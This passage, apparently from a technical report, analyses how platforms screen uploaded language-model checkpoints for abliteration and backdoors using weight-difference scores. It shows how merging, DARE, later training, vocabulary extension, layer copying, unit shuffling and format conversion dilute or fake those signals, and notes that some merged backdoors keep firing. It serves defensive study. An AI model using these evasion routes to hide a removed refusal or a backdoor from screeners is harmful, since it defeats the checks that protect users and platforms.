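The effect on E1 depends on how many directions the harmless change is spread over. If the two stages use different input patterns and output directions, ΔW has the singular values of both. A harmless change of norm 3 spread evenly over 100 directions has singular values of 0.3. The edit has a singular value of 1, so it is still the strongest direction, and E1 is 1/10. The same harmless change spread evenly over only four directions, as a rank-4 LoRA adapter might produce, has singular values of 1.5. E1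 is then 2.25/10, or 0.225, and measures a harmless direction. A platform that expects abliterated models to score near 1 would pass both checkpoints.

As with rounding noise, the edit keeps its singular value of 1, so an auditor can still look for it among the individual directions. Four harmless directions with singular values of 1.5 would fill all four places in the token lists of Petrowitsch and colleagues. But a harmless change of norm 3 can have at most eight directions with singular values above 1, because nine would need a squared norm above 9. An auditor who read nine directions would therefore still find the edit.

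The formula can also be used to estimate r from a measured E1. Hurtado's E1 of 0.77 after subtracting the wrong base gives an r of about 0.55, if the weight change from chat training was orthogonal to the edit and had no stronger direction of its own. That would make the chat training change roughly half the size of the edit in the matrices that Hurtado scored. The E1 of 1.0 after safety training implies an r of at most about 0.23, so safety training must have changed those matrices very little. These estimates are rough because Hurtado's E1 is an average over many matrices.

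Dilution works differently for the alignment score of Bao and colleagues, which compares amounts rather than squares. Suppose H matches the harmful reference, B matches the non-harmful one, and the two references are orthogonal and of equal size. The best mixture then contains 1 part of the harmful reference and 3 parts of the other, so the score is 0.25. If B instead resembles neither reference, which may be true of Finnish training, it adds almost nothing to either amount and the score stays near 1. This is the main advantage of the alignment score over E1 for checkpoints with a long history. In their experiments, the score rose with the harmful fraction of the training data, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992 in four models. However, those runs mixed harmful and harmless examples in a single stage, and successive stages could behave differently.

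### Stages that overlap or oppose each other

The weight differences of fine-tunes from a common base are usually close to orthogonal. The median cosine across Li and colleagues' 1,542 comparisons was 0.0006. Exceptions included three preference-tuned versions of a small Qwen model, with cosines of 0.9999 or more, and two Gemma fine-tunes from the same institute, with a cosine of 0.58. Unlike these siblings, successive training stages start from different weights, so their cosines could be larger, especially if a later stage repeats or corrects an earlier one.

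With r still at 3, a cosine of 0.5 gives a harmful fraction of 1/13, or 0.08, and a cosine of −0.5 gives 1/7, or 0.14. It looks as if opposition makes the harmful stage easier to see, but the fraction only rises because cancellation has made the total smaller. It can even exceed 1, so it is no longer really a share. The amount of ΔW that points along H is more informative. In units of H, it is

1 + rc,

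which is 2.5 for a cosine of 0.5 and −0.5 for a cosine of −0.5. In the second case the total points slightly away from the harmful change, and a score that measures alignment with H alone turns negative. Bao and colleagues don't allow negative amounts, so if their non-harmful reference is orthogonal to H, the harmful amount becomes 0 and so does the score. The reversal happens whenever c is below −1/r. A large later stage therefore needs only a mild opposition, −0.33 when r is 3, to erase the alignment signal completely. Whether it has also removed the harmful behaviour is a separate question.

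Abliteration has a convenient property if it comes last. Suppose training has changed the base matrix W₀ by B before someone removes the direction r̂ from the result. The total is

ΔW = (B − r̂ r̂ᵀ B) − r̂ r̂ᵀ W₀.

The bracket has no component along r̂, because the edit also removed that part of the training. The last term is exactly the change that abliterating the untouched base along r̂ would have produced. The two terms are orthogonal whatever the training was, so 1/(1 + r²) holds exactly, with r computed from the bracket. A platform that knows r̂ could check whether r̂ᵀΔW equals −r̂ᵀW₀, and the size of the earlier training would not affect the result. Training after the edit can add a component along r̂ again, and the check may then fail.

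### Averaging with the base and with other models

The simplest merge takes a weighted average of an upload and its base. Write τ for the fine-tune's difference from the base and λ for its weight in the average:

W = (1 − λ)W₀ + λ(W₀ + τ), and so ΔW = λτ.

Averaging a model equally with its base halves the Frobenius norm of the weight difference but leaves the singular directions unchanged. E1, the token lists and the normalized alignment score don't depend on scale, so averaging with the base pushes only scores that grow with the size of the difference towards false negatives.

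A platform can correct for this by rescaling ΔW. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) searches for backdoor triggers by measuring how strongly ΔW acts on each vocabulary token. Scaling every ΔW to the median norm of clean fine-tunes cut the false positives from two of six clean models to none, with every backdoor still detected. Those false positives came from mismatched training recipes rather than merging, but the same rescaling would also undo a merge that multiplies ΔW by a constant.

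In bf16, rounding can change the direction of ΔW when a lightly trained model is merged with its base. If a fine-tuned weight is one bf16 step away from its base value, the equal-weight average lies exactly halfway between two storable values. The usual rule for ties rounds to the value whose last bit is zero, so about half of these weights return to their base value and the rest keep the full step. The merge therefore adds some scatter to ΔW as well as shrinking it.

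The choice of base also matters for these merges. People sometimes average a chat model with the pretrained model it came from, for example to make its stated confidence more accurate. Measured from the pretrained model, ΔW is λτ. Measured from the chat model, it is −(1 − λ)τ, a partial reversal of all the chat training, including the safety training. An alignment score could flag this reversal, and the flag would be partly right. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that, as the pretrained model's weight in the merge increased, toxicity safety in two such models declined to about the pretrained model's level, while scores on hazardous knowledge hardly moved. It argues that such a merge creates no new risk because the pretrained model is already public. A platform that promises its users a safe chat model may still consider the merge a risk.

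Averaging n fine-tunes of the same base gives

ΔW = (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)/n.

Averaging n models gives the sum of their updates, as with successive stages, divided by n. Averaging the abliterated model with a harmless fine-tune of norm 3 leaves the harmful share at one tenth but halves the total norm from 3.16 to 1.58. If all n updates are orthogonal and equal in size, each has a share of 1/n, and the merge's norm is 1/√n times that of a single update. Averaging therefore tends to lower both E1 and size, which produces false negatives.

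Averaging models can also raise E1 if their weight changes share a direction. Suppose four harmless fine-tunes each have a squared norm of 1. Of this, 0.2 lies along a direction all four share, perhaps from learning the same chat format, and 0.8 is spread thinly over directions that are unrelated from model to model. Each fine-tune has an E1 of about 0.2. Averaging leaves the shared part at 0.2 but reduces the unrelated part to 0.8/4, which is also 0.2. E1 is then about 0.5, although nobody has made a narrow edit. This may be one reason for the false alarms Hurtado saw on merges.

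SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, moves from one model to another along an arc instead of a straight line. If Ω is the angle between two weight matrices, each treated as one long list of numbers, then

W = [sin((1 − t)Ω) W₁ + sin(tΩ) W₂] / sin Ω,

where t sets the position between them. For two fine-tunes the arc is almost straight. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with weights of typical size 0.02 has a norm of about 82, so two orthogonal updates of norm 1 put the models only 0.017 radians apart, or about one degree. At the midpoint, SLERP differs from the plain average by about 0.003 in norm, while the average itself has a ΔW of 0.71. A screener can treat the two rules alike unless the updates are very large.

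### TIES and the largest changes

Plain averaging weakens every model's contribution, including the useful ones. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, designed a rule to reduce this loss. It has three steps, followed by a scaling factor:

1. Trim: in each update, keep the largest entries by absolute value (20 percent in their standard recipe) and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect signs: at each position, add up the trimmed entries of all models and take the sign of the sum.
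3. Average: at each position, take the mean of only those nonzero entries that have the elected sign.

Suppose two updates are (0.6, −0.4, 0.1, 0.05) and (−0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1), and the rule keeps the half of each with the largest magnitudes. Trimming leaves (0.6, −0.4, 0, 0) and (−0.2, 0, 0.5, 0), which sum to (0.4, −0.4, 0.5, 0). The first sum is positive, so the rule drops the −0.2 and keeps the 0.6 at full size. The merged update is (0.6, −0.4, 0.5, 0). Its norm is 0.88, which is larger than the norm of either original (0.73 and 0.56) and more than twice that of the plain average (0.40).

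A size score will therefore be higher for a TIES merge than for an average of the same models, and a threshold set on single fine-tunes may flag the merge. E1 should fall when a harmful update merges with broad ones, for the same reason as before. Trimming also lowers E1, but only a little. If trimming a rank-one edit H keeps a fraction f of its squared norm, the trimmed matrix has an inner product of f‖H‖² with H, so its largest singular value is at least f‖H‖ and E1 is at least f. If the entries of the edit's input pattern and output direction are normally distributed, the largest 20 percent of the edit's entries hold about 85 percent of its squared norm, so E1 stays above roughly 0.85. This bound applies directly when there is only one fine-tune. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes such a merge, where no signs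 conflict and the procedure reduces to trimming and scaling.

A model card that names TIES doesn't show which formula the uploader used. *SimMerge* (2026) defines a TIES-style rule that trims and compares the weights themselves instead of the updates, setting small weights to zero. If the weights follow a bell curve with a typical size of 0.02 and the threshold is 0.005, this rule would set about a fifth of the weights in the example matrix to zero. Those changes alone would give ΔW a norm of 5.2, five times that of the abliteration edit, without any training.

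### DARE and the tenfold squared norm

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes DARE, short for "drop and rescale", which sets each entry of an update to zero with probability p before merging and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p). At a drop rate of 90 percent, ten entries of 0.002 typically become nine zeros and one 0.02. The sum is still 0.02, but the sum of squares rises from 0.00004 to 0.0004.

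In general, an entry δ survives with probability 1 − p, so its expected value and expected square are

(1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) = δ

(1 − p) × δ²/(1 − p)² = δ²/(1 − p).

Yu and colleagues use the first line to explain why the model's outputs stay the same on average. By the second line, a 90 percent drop rate multiplies the expected squared norm by 10 and the norm by about 3.16, and a 99 percent rate multiplies them by 100 and 10. The average of two orthogonal fine-tunes of norm 1 has norm 0.71, but if the uploader first applies DARE at 90 percent to each, the norm is about 2.24. A harmless merge can therefore trigger a size alarm that neither fine-tune would have triggered by itself.

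Uploaders don't always choose such high rates. *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025) reported its best DARE results on one Gemma model at a drop rate of 0.3, which multiplies the squared norm by only 1.4. Yu and colleagues also found that DARE fails after continued pretraining, which changes the weights much more than ordinary fine-tuning does.

The added norm is random noise around the original update. For a rank-one edit of norm 1 with entries of roughly equal size, DARE at 90 percent adds noise of norm 3. The top singular value is still about 1, but the total squared norm is 10, so E1 drops from 1 to about 0.1. E1 drops just as far for a harmless rank-one LoRA adapter, so DARE removes this false alarm as well as hiding an abliteration. The noise edge for this matrix is only 0.09, and a platform that compares the top singular value with this edge can recover the edit more easily than after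 4-bit quantization. The alignment score should hardly change, because DARE preserves the expected inner product with each reference.

DARE also leaves a visible pattern. After a 90 percent drop, nine in ten entries exactly equal the base, and they are scattered evenly over the matrix. A merge of two such updates leaves about 81 percent of entries unchanged. A platform that detects this pattern can estimate the drop rate p from the proportion of zeros in the weight difference and correct the size score before comparing it with a threshold.

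The table gives the predicted direction of error for each operation, assuming thresholds set on single, unmerged fine-tunes.

| Operation | Size score | E1 | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later harmless training | Rises: false positives | Falls: false negatives | Falls if the training resembles the non-harmful reference |
| Average with the base | Falls: false negatives | Unchanged | Unchanged |
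| Average or SLERP with other fine-tunes | Usually falls: false negatives | Usually falls: false negatives; rises if the models share a direction | Moves towards whichever reference the other models resemble |
| TIES | Higher than after averaging: false positives | Usually falls: false negatives | Favours the model with the largest entries |
| DARE at 90 percent | Rises about threefold: false positives | Falls up to tenfold: false negatives | Nearly unchanged |

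### Whether the behaviour survives

A weaker signal in ΔW doesn't mean that the merged model behaves less harmfully. Preliminary evidence comes from ordinary skills. When Yadav and colleagues averaged models for two tasks, this halved each update, but the merged model lost only about 10 percent of the separate models' accuracy. With TIES it lost almost none. Larger merges lose more accuracy. Averaging seven fine-tunes of the language model T5-large reduced mean accuracy from 88.8 to 59.6 percent, while merging with TIES instead reduced it to 74.4 percent.

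With DARE, Yu and colleagues could drop 90 percent of the update, and sometimes 99 percent, without a significant loss of performance, even though the update's squared norm grew many times larger. Researchers disagree about why this works. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that the dropping need not be random, as long as the changes have a random effect on the model's error. The competing explanations concern average performance on test questions, and they might not hold for a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase.

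*Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposes defending against backdoors by averaging a suspect model with others from public hubs, on the hypothesis that this weakens the hidden behaviour. Results from image generators suggest that the outcome is closer to all or nothing. *DiffSafeMerge* (2026), a study of backdoors in diffusion models, reports that the hidden behaviour disappeared after merging in 10 of 14 cases. In three others the trigger still worked 48 to 100 percent of the time, and in the remaining case it worked 0.2 percent of the time. The sum of the updates would not have predicted this split. The study also used backdoors built to survive merging, so these proportions may not apply to accidental inheritance, and language models may differ from image generators.

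Safety training doesn't blend smoothly either. *AlignMerge* (2025) gives examples in which a plain merge of a safety-trained model and a more capable one produced borderline answers to harmful prompts, and others in which the merged model refused harmless requests. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merged selected layers of fine-tuned models to restore their safety and found that linear merging gave similar results with and without DARE. The two methods produce ΔW matrices with different expected norms, so a score based on the size of ΔW could separate models that behave much the same. TIES improved safety in one experiment but made the model more harmful in some others.

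After finding the trace of a backdoor in a set of weights, Khilar restored all those weights to their base values, and the trigger still worked 97 percent of the time. The trace was a reliable sign that the backdoor existed, but the backdoor didn't depend on the weights that contained the trace. A merge could therefore weaken such a trace and leave the backdoor working.

None of these studies measures both screening scores and behaviour for the same merged models. The merging experiments measure behaviour without calculating screening scores. Li and colleagues examined the weights of TIES and SLERP merges to place them in a family tree, but didn't test how the merged models behave. To fill this gap, someone would have to merge a model of known harmfulness with harmless ones at several ratios, and record E1, the alignment score and the rate of harmful responses for each result. Until then,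 a platform can use the algebra to predict how far a merge will move the screening scores, but it can't take a lower score as evidence that the merged model is safer.

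## Vocabulary extension and resized embedding tables

Adding a token gives the embedding table and the output layer one more row each, whereas training and merging leave every matrix the same shape. A platform cannot subtract a table of 32,000 rows from one of 49,953 until it decides how to handle the extra rows. Depending on that choice, a harmless language model can trigger the largest alarm in the collection, or the comparison can omit hundreds of millions of trained weights.

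### Why tables grow

Developers usually extend a vocabulary to handle another language more efficiently. A tokenizer built mostly from English text splits other scripts into small pieces. Cui, Yang and Yao (2023), in *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca*, note that the original LLaMA vocabulary covers fewer than a thousand Chinese characters and breaks each of the others into three or four byte tokens. Their 28-character sample sentence takes 35 tokens with the original tokenizer and 16 with their extended one. Chaudhary (2026), in *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer*, found that Qwen3 needs 4.42 times as many tokens for Nepali sentences as for their English translations. The extra tokens cost users money, make them wait longer and take up more of the context window.

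Developers also add a few tokens for the software around a model. Chat models need markers for where each turn begins and ends, and models that call tools often get markers for the call and its result. Programs use a padding token to bring short texts up to the length of the longest one in a batch. Llama 2 came without one, so Hugging Face tells users to add it and resize the table, and the extra row makes a plain subtraction fail.

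Some embedding tables have more rows than the tokenizer has tokens, because graphics chips multiply matrices faster when the dimensions are multiples of a number such as 8 or 128. In the forum thread *How can I pad the vocab to a set multiple?*, a user with 52,153 tokens wants a table of 52,160 rows for this reason. Developers of base models also pad their tables before release. Chaudhary counts 151,665 tokens in the Qwen2.5 tokenizer, but the smaller Qwen2.5 models have 151,936 rows, which is 1,187 times 128 and leaves 271 spare. An uploader can assign new tokens to the spare rows without resizing the table. The subtraction then runs normally, but a few rows of ΔW are the difference between a trained token's row and filler.

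### What happens in a resize

A common tool for the job is Transformers, Hugging Face's model library, and its function for resizing token embeddings. MindNLP's *modeling_utils*, a port of that library to another framework, shows the order of the steps:

1. Create a table with the requested number of rows, rounded up if the user asks for a multiple.
2. Copy the old rows to the same positions and put the new ones at the end.
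3. If the output layer is a separate matrix, resize it in the same way.
4. Write the new row count into the configuration.
5. If the model ties its tables, meaning that one matrix serves as both embedding table and output layer, point the output layer at the new table.

The new rows need starting values. Hugging Face's *模型* ("Models"), the documentation from around version 4.56, gives the default as a random draw from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the old rows. The code first divides that covariance by a billion, so the new rows are practically copies of the average row. The alternative is to draw each entry at random around zero, with a standard deviation that the configuration sets, usually 0.02 for Llama models. Version 5 of the library still offers resizing, according to Hugging Face's *Models*, but a screener should look up the default for the version an uploader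 used. In torchtune, every new row is exactly the average of the old rows, according to PyTorch's *resize_token_embeddings*.

Random starting values for new tokens can ruin a model. Stanford NLP's *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models* adds names from *The Lord of the Rings* to a model's vocabulary and, without further training, prompts it to continue a sentence about dogs. The model generates only "Aragorn" and "Frodo". A row of small random numbers gives a new token a score near zero, so the model is far more likely to generate that token if it gives all its ordinary tokens scores far below zero.

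An average row avoids this. Its score is the average of the old tokens' scores s₁ to s_V, and the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials. With k new rows,

k · exp(average of s) ≤ (k/V) · (exp s₁ + … + exp s_V),

so the new tokens together take at most k/(V + k) of the probability. In practice they take far less, because a few likely tokens account for most of the sum on the right. A fresh resize of this kind therefore changes the model's behaviour very little.

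Tying creates two problems for a screener. A program that lists a tied table under both of its names counts every change twice, which makes that part of the norm 1.41 times too large. If an uploader saves a separate output layer for a model whose base had none, that layer has no counterpart of the same name in the base, and the platform should compare it with the base's embedding table.

The platform should also read the stored matrices directly instead of loading the upload into the base's architecture. The Transformers library raises an error when the table sizes differ. A setting suppresses the error, but the library then fills the mismatched table with newly initialized values, so ΔW for that table no longer depends on the upload.

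### A Chinese extension of Llama, row by row

Cui and colleagues trained a Chinese tokenizer with 20,000 tokens and merged it with LLaMA's 32,000. The two vocabularies shared 2,047 tokens, so the merged one has 49,953, and the embedding table and output layer each gained 17,953 rows. In the 7B model, where a row has 4,096 numbers, each grew from 131 million numbers to 205 million. The chat version, Chinese Alpaca, has 49,954 rows because it includes a padding token, so plain subtraction fails even between the project's own two models. *Bailong* (2024) describes a larger extension for Traditional Chinese that took Llama 2 from 32,000 rows to 59,271.

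Appending rows to an embedding table leaves the old rows unchanged, as Cui and colleagues point out, but the training that follows changes them. In the first of two training stages for the basic 7B model, they froze every inner layer and trained only the embeddings, which they list as 2.97 percent of the model's weights. That share matches the whole enlarged table, which holds 205 million of about 6.89 billion weights. The new rows alone would be 1.07 percent, so the old rows were trainable too.

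The second stage trained both tables and added rank-8 LoRA adapters to the four attention matrices in each layer. The published share of trainable parameters rises to 6.06 percent, which matches 409 million parameters in the tables plus 8.4 million in the adapters. The tables therefore held about 98 percent of the parameters trained in this stage.

### Three treatments of the new rows

One option is to pretend that the base had rows of zeros and count each new row as a change from nothing. If the entries have typical size s and each row has d of them, k new rows contribute a norm of s√(dk). Dividing by the square root of the table's rows times columns, as before, gives a size score of

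s√(k/(V + k))

even if no old row has changed. A typical size of 0.02 is realistic. Chaudhary measured an average row norm of about 0.98 in Llama-3.2-1B, whose rows have 2,048 numbers, which works out at 0.022 per entry. The table uses 0.02, a width of 4,096 and a base with 32,000 rows.

| Rows added | Example | Norm of the new rows | Size score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One padding token | 1.28 | 0.00011 |
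| 128 | One token, then rounding up to a multiple of 128 | 14.5 | 0.0013 |
| 17,953 | Chinese LLaMA, per table | 171 | 0.012 |
| 27,271 | *Bailong*, per table | 211 | 0.014 |

A single padding row has a norm of 1.28, the same as the earlier estimate for removing a refusal direction from a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. It also has rank one, so its E1 is 1. A harmless padding token therefore looks like an abliteration on both measures. Initializing new rows to the average existing row usually makes the norm smaller, since unrelated rows partly cancel when averaged, but E1 is still 1 because even thousands of identical rows form a rank-one matrix.

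With the full Chinese extension, counting the new rows from zero causes both kinds of error. The new rows in the two tables have a combined norm of 242.5. Abliterating the model as well would edit its 64 writers. Assuming the same typical weight size, those edits have a norm of about 13.9 and raise the total only to 242.9. The platform would flag the harmless version and could barely distinguish it from the abliterated one.

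A second treatment drops the new rows and subtracts only the first 32,000. After a resize without training, ΔW is exactly zero, as it should be. But this leaves 36 percent of each table in the Chinese model unexamined, including the row of any new token that someone has trained as a backdoor trigger.

The third option is to drop both tables. Li and colleagues leave out the embeddings, the output layer and the normalization weights because they want to compare changes across shared inner layers. This avoids all problems with table size and row order. However, a copy of Chinese LLaMA-7B saved after its first training stage would have a ΔW of zero in every layer compared, despite the 205 million trainable weights in its embedding table.

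A screener who knows how the new rows were initialized can compare them with those starting values instead of with zeros. Chaudhary starts each new token at the average of the rows for the old pieces it replaces, and *Bailong* also derives new rows from the old byte-level pieces. If a new word consists of three old pieces, the screener can average those three rows in the base and subtract the result from the uploaded row, which leaves only the effect of training. This doesn't work for *AweDist* (2025), which learns each new row by matching the model's internal activations on the old pieces, because the screener would have to run the model to reproduce the row.

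### When the same row means another token

Inserting a token anywhere but at the end shifts all the rows after it. In an example in TensorFlow's *tf.keras.utils.warmstart_embedding_matrix*, the old vocabulary is an unknown-word token followed by "a", "b" and "c". The new vocabulary adds a second unknown-word token before "a", so the row that represented "a" now represents an unknown word, and the row that represented "b" now represents "a". Replacing the tokenizer has the same effect on a larger scale.

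If two embedding tables have the same number of rows, subtracting one from the other runs without a warning, even if their rows are unrelated. Two unrelated rows of norm 1.28 differ by about 1.81. Over 32,000 rows, this gives a difference with norm 324, which is larger than the base table's own norm of 229.

The remedy is to match rows by their token strings. TensorFlow's function moves old rows to their new positions when a vocabulary changes, and AdapterHub's *Embeddings* describes copying the rows of tokens that two tokenizers share. A platform can use the same lookup to find each string that occurs in both tokenizers, subtract the base's row for it from the upload's, and report how many strings had no match. It first has to convert the strings to one notation, since tokenizers mark a leading space with different characters. It also has to read the separate list of added tokens, which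 contains 11,080 strings in one Sinhala version of Llama-3 that Chaudhary examined.

A token can have the same string in both vocabularies but be used differently after the extension. The original LLaMA tokenizer splits 人工智能, the Chinese word for artificial intelligence, into four characters, while the extended one treats it as a single token. The embedding rows for the four characters remain and still match by string, but those tokens now appear less often and in different contexts, so further training changes their rows for reasons unrelated to the characters' meaning.

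Extending a vocabulary can change how the tokenizer splits even text in the original language. Chaudhary found that some released extensions reorder the tokenizer's merge rules, which makes one Telugu version of Llama-3 use 6.5 percent more tokens for English. Software can also change how text is split. In Transformers version 5, one Qwen tokenizer class uses a standard splitting pattern instead of the one in the uploaded file, so the same checkpoint can process text differently with no change in ΔW.

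### How training moves the old rows

The output layer gives every row a reason to move. If h is the final running total for some context, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the row of token v is

(p_v − y_v) h,

where p_v is the model's probability for v, and y_v is 1 if v is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. Since p_v is never exactly zero, each training step pushes every row, including those of tokens that never occur in the training text. Optimizers such as AdamW scale their steps by the recent size of the gradient, so a weak but steady push can still move a row noticeably. A separate embedding table behaves differently: a row there receives a gradient only when its token occurs in the input.

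If a token is absent from the training text, the gradient only pushes its embedding away from the contexts in that text. Many absent tokens should therefore drift in a similar direction, which would concentrate the table's ΔW and raise its E1 without any narrow edit. This prediction follows from the gradient and would be easy to test on a model that has a multilingual vocabulary but was trained in one language.

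Chaudhary recorded the movement of the embedding row for the beginning-of-text token in Llama-3.2-1B, which had no added tokens and uses one table for its input and output embeddings. That token never occurred in the training data for these runs. When the run began by training the whole table at a high learning rate, the row's norm grew from 0.863 to 0.896, so the row must have moved by at least 0.033. If all 128,256 rows moved only that far, the table's ΔW would have a norm of 11.8.

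### The Nepali experiment

Chaudhary's main purpose was to find out why adding tokens helps Nepali so little in some models. Before Llama-3 and Qwen3 join characters into tokens, a splitting rule cuts the text into chunks, and it cuts Nepali words at every vowel sign. New tokens can't cross these cuts. The experiment compares three versions of Llama-3.2-1B and of Qwen3-0.6B:

- R0 keeps the original tokenizer.
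- R1 adds 32,000 tokens under the original splitting rule.
- R2 repairs the rule and adds 32,000 tokens under the new one.

All three train on the same gigabyte of Nepali and gigabyte of English in the same order. Comparing R0 with R1 shows the effect of extending the vocabulary, and comparing R1 with R2 shows the effect of the splitting rule at a constant table size. R1 and R2 also illustrate the matching problem, because their tables have the same shape but the last 32,000 rows represent different sets of tokens.

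Chaudhary scored the models by the number of bits they need to encode each byte of unseen Nepali text, where lower is better. Llama's score fell from 0.766 before training to 0.471 for R0, 0.483 for R1 and 0.509 for R2. Qwen's fell from 0.852 to 0.501, 0.561 and 0.570. R0, which has no new rows, improved most in both cases, so the size of the table is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) reports a similar result for Chinese: extending Mixtral's vocabulary shortened the encoded text by 32.6 percent but improved neither Chinese nor English performance. A reference set for language models therefore needs harmless examples both with and without an extended vocabulary.

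Immediately after the resize, the scores for old tokens on an English sample differed from the base model's by less than 0.0001. English text also kept the same tokens in all three versions. But after training, every Llama version encoded English slightly worse, at about 0.80 bits per byte instead of 0.788. Training must have changed the old rows, the inner layers or both enough to affect English text, which the extension was designed to leave alone.

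Chaudhary measured prediction quality, not weight differences, but the same design would suit a test of screening scores if it allowed for training length. Better tokenizers encode the same documents in fewer tokens, so on Llama R0 took 797 steps, R1 took 737 and R2 took 546. A smaller inner ΔW in R2 could therefore reflect the shorter run. Chaudhary also trained a version of R2 for 737 steps, which removes the difference from R1 but repeats 35 percent of the data.

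### Including or excluding the tables

Leaving the embedding tables out of the main score is the safer choice for most harmful edits. Abliteration also edits the matrices that write to the residual stream, and harmful fine-tuning usually changes the inner layers, so the score can still detect both. Including the tables would flag nearly every language extension if the new rows were compared with zero, and many even if only the old rows were compared, because extension training changes those too.

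The exception is a harmful change stored only in the tables, for example in the row of a single trigger word. The platform can look for such a change by scoring each matched row separately. In the illustration where every row of Llama-3.2-1B moved by 0.033, moving one row by 1 instead would raise the norm of the table's ΔW only from 11.82 to 11.86, but that row's change would be 30 times as large as the others. New rows are harder to judge because training has to move them far from any starting value before they are useful. A large change there is normal, so a trigger among 17,953 new Chinese tokens may not stand out by its norm.

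## Changed architectures and reordered parameters

When a new tokenizer reorders an embedding table, a screener can match the rows by their token strings. The rows and columns inside a model's layers have no such labels. File converters and quantizers rearrange or rescale them without changing what the model does, and developers who resize a model add, delete or copy whole layers. In both cases, before subtracting, the screener has to work out which base weight, if any, each uploaded weight corresponds to.

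### A shuffle in a two-unit network

Take an MLP block with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. The reader has the rows (0.5, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0.7), and the writer is the small base matrix used earlier, with the rows (1.0, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8). For the input (2, 1), the hidden units take the values 1.1 and 0.3, and the outputs are

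1.0 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 1.22

0.2 × 1.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.46.

Now swap the two hidden units, which exchanges the reader's rows and the writer's columns. The hidden values become 0.3 and 1.1, and the outputs are

0.4 × 0.3 + 1.0 × 1.1 = 1.22

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.46.

The same holds for any input, because the swap only changes the order in which the block adds its terms. But the reader's ΔW has a norm of 1.30, larger than the reader's own norm of 0.89. The writer's ΔW, from the earlier example, has a norm of 1.2.

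In a 4,096-by-4,096 writer with weights of typical size 0.02, swapping two hidden units produces a rank-one ΔW of norm 2.56. Its E1 is 1 and its norm is twice that of an abliteration edit, so both scores raise a false alarm. Shuffling all the units produces a ΔW of norm about 116, compared with 82 for the matrix itself. The size score still raises a false alarm, but E1 is at most about 8/4096, or 0.002, so it would miss any abliteration underneath. When Petrowitsch and colleagues shuffled and rescaled the hidden units of a backdoored model, the target word dropped from 28th to 2,032nd in the readout of ΔW. Its ranks in comparisons of activations and outputs did not change.

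Rescaling has a similar effect. Most current MLP blocks multiply the results of two input matrices, gate and up, unit by unit before applying the down matrix. Doubling every up weight and halving every down weight leaves the outputs unchanged, but the up matrix now differs from the base by as much as the original matrix's norm.

### Conversion software that rewrites weights

Converting a checkpoint between file formats can reorder its parameters, which ordinary training rarely does. Llama models use rotary position embedding, which marks each token's position by rotating pairs of entries in the query and key vectors. Meta's original version pairs neighbouring entries, while Hugging Face's pairs each entry with the one half a head away (the first with the 65th in a head of 128). Hugging Face's conversion script therefore reorders the rows of the query and key matrices. The llama.cpp converter,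 which produces GGUF files, restores Llama's original row order but leaves the rows of some other families, such as Qwen2, where they are.

Attention multiplies query and key entries position by position and adds the products, so reordering both in the same way doesn't change the result. In the weights, however, only the first and last of a head's 128 rows stay in place. For the example matrix, ΔW has a norm of 115, although the conversion involves no training. The conversion does not reorder the value matrix or either writer, so it does not affect E1 over the writers. It can change the alignment score of Bao and colleagues, which covers query matrices by default.

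Some architectures store the query, key and value matrices as one tall matrix. Microsoft's Phi-3 stacks the three one above the other, while GPT-NeoX groups the rows by attention head, so cutting its matrix into thirds would leave query, key and value rows in every piece. A threshold set for separate matrices also doesn't carry over to a fused one. Suppose the query, key and value matrices each have a rank-one ΔW of equal size, and therefore an E1 of 1. The stacked matrix also has an E1 of 1 if all three respond to the same input pattern, but only 1/3 if their patterns are perpendicular.

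Other conversions change the weights' values. Before each block, a normalization step rescales the residual stream and multiplies every channel by a stored gain. Software can fold these gains into the matrices that follow:

W′ = W · diag(γ), with all gains then set to 1,

where diag(γ) multiplies each column of W by the gain for that channel. If every gain were 0.5, ΔW would be −0.5W, with a norm of 41 in the example. The gains can also differ by convention alone. Google's Gemma 2 stores each gain minus one, and llama.cpp's converter adds the one back, so every gain in the GGUF file differs from the original by exactly 1.

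Some quantizers also rewrite a model before they round it. AWQ's channel rescaling is one example. QuaRot and SpinQuant instead rotate the channels, which spreads unusually large values over many of them. A rotation multiplies the matrix by an orthogonal matrix R and the incoming list by its inverse Rᵀ:

(WR)(Rᵀx) = Wx.

For a random rotation, ΔW = W(R − I) again has a norm of about 116. Sorting rows or columns can't fix this comparison, because every stored entry is a weighted sum of thousands of base entries.

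### Added, removed and copied layers

A rewrite keeps the model's architecture, but a structural change alters the number of layers, the number of units or the kind of block. A platform that pairs layers by position will then often pair the wrong ones.

The South Korean company Upstage built SOLAR 10.7B from Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. It made two copies, removed the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, joined the two remaining 24-layer stacks into a 48-layer model, and trained it further. Every SOLAR layer comes from a Mistral layer, but only the first 24 are in their original positions. Layers 25 to 48 come from Mistral's layers 9 to 32, so the platform should subtract 16 from their number to find the matching layer. Pairing by position would compare layers 25 to 32 with the wrong Mistral layers and leave layers 33 to 48 without a match.

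LLaMA Pro, from Tencent's ARC Lab, inserts layers instead. It adds a copy after every fourth layer of Llama 2-7B, for a total of 40 layers, and sets the copy's two writers to zero so that the new layer contributes nothing at first. Training then changes only the eight new layers. Matching layers by position pairs only the first four with the layers they came from. With the correct pairing, all 32 original layers have a ΔW of zero, so a screener who ignores the new layers would conclude that the model had no further training. A new layer's readers can be compared with those of the layer it was copied from, but its writers must be compared with zero, their value when training began.

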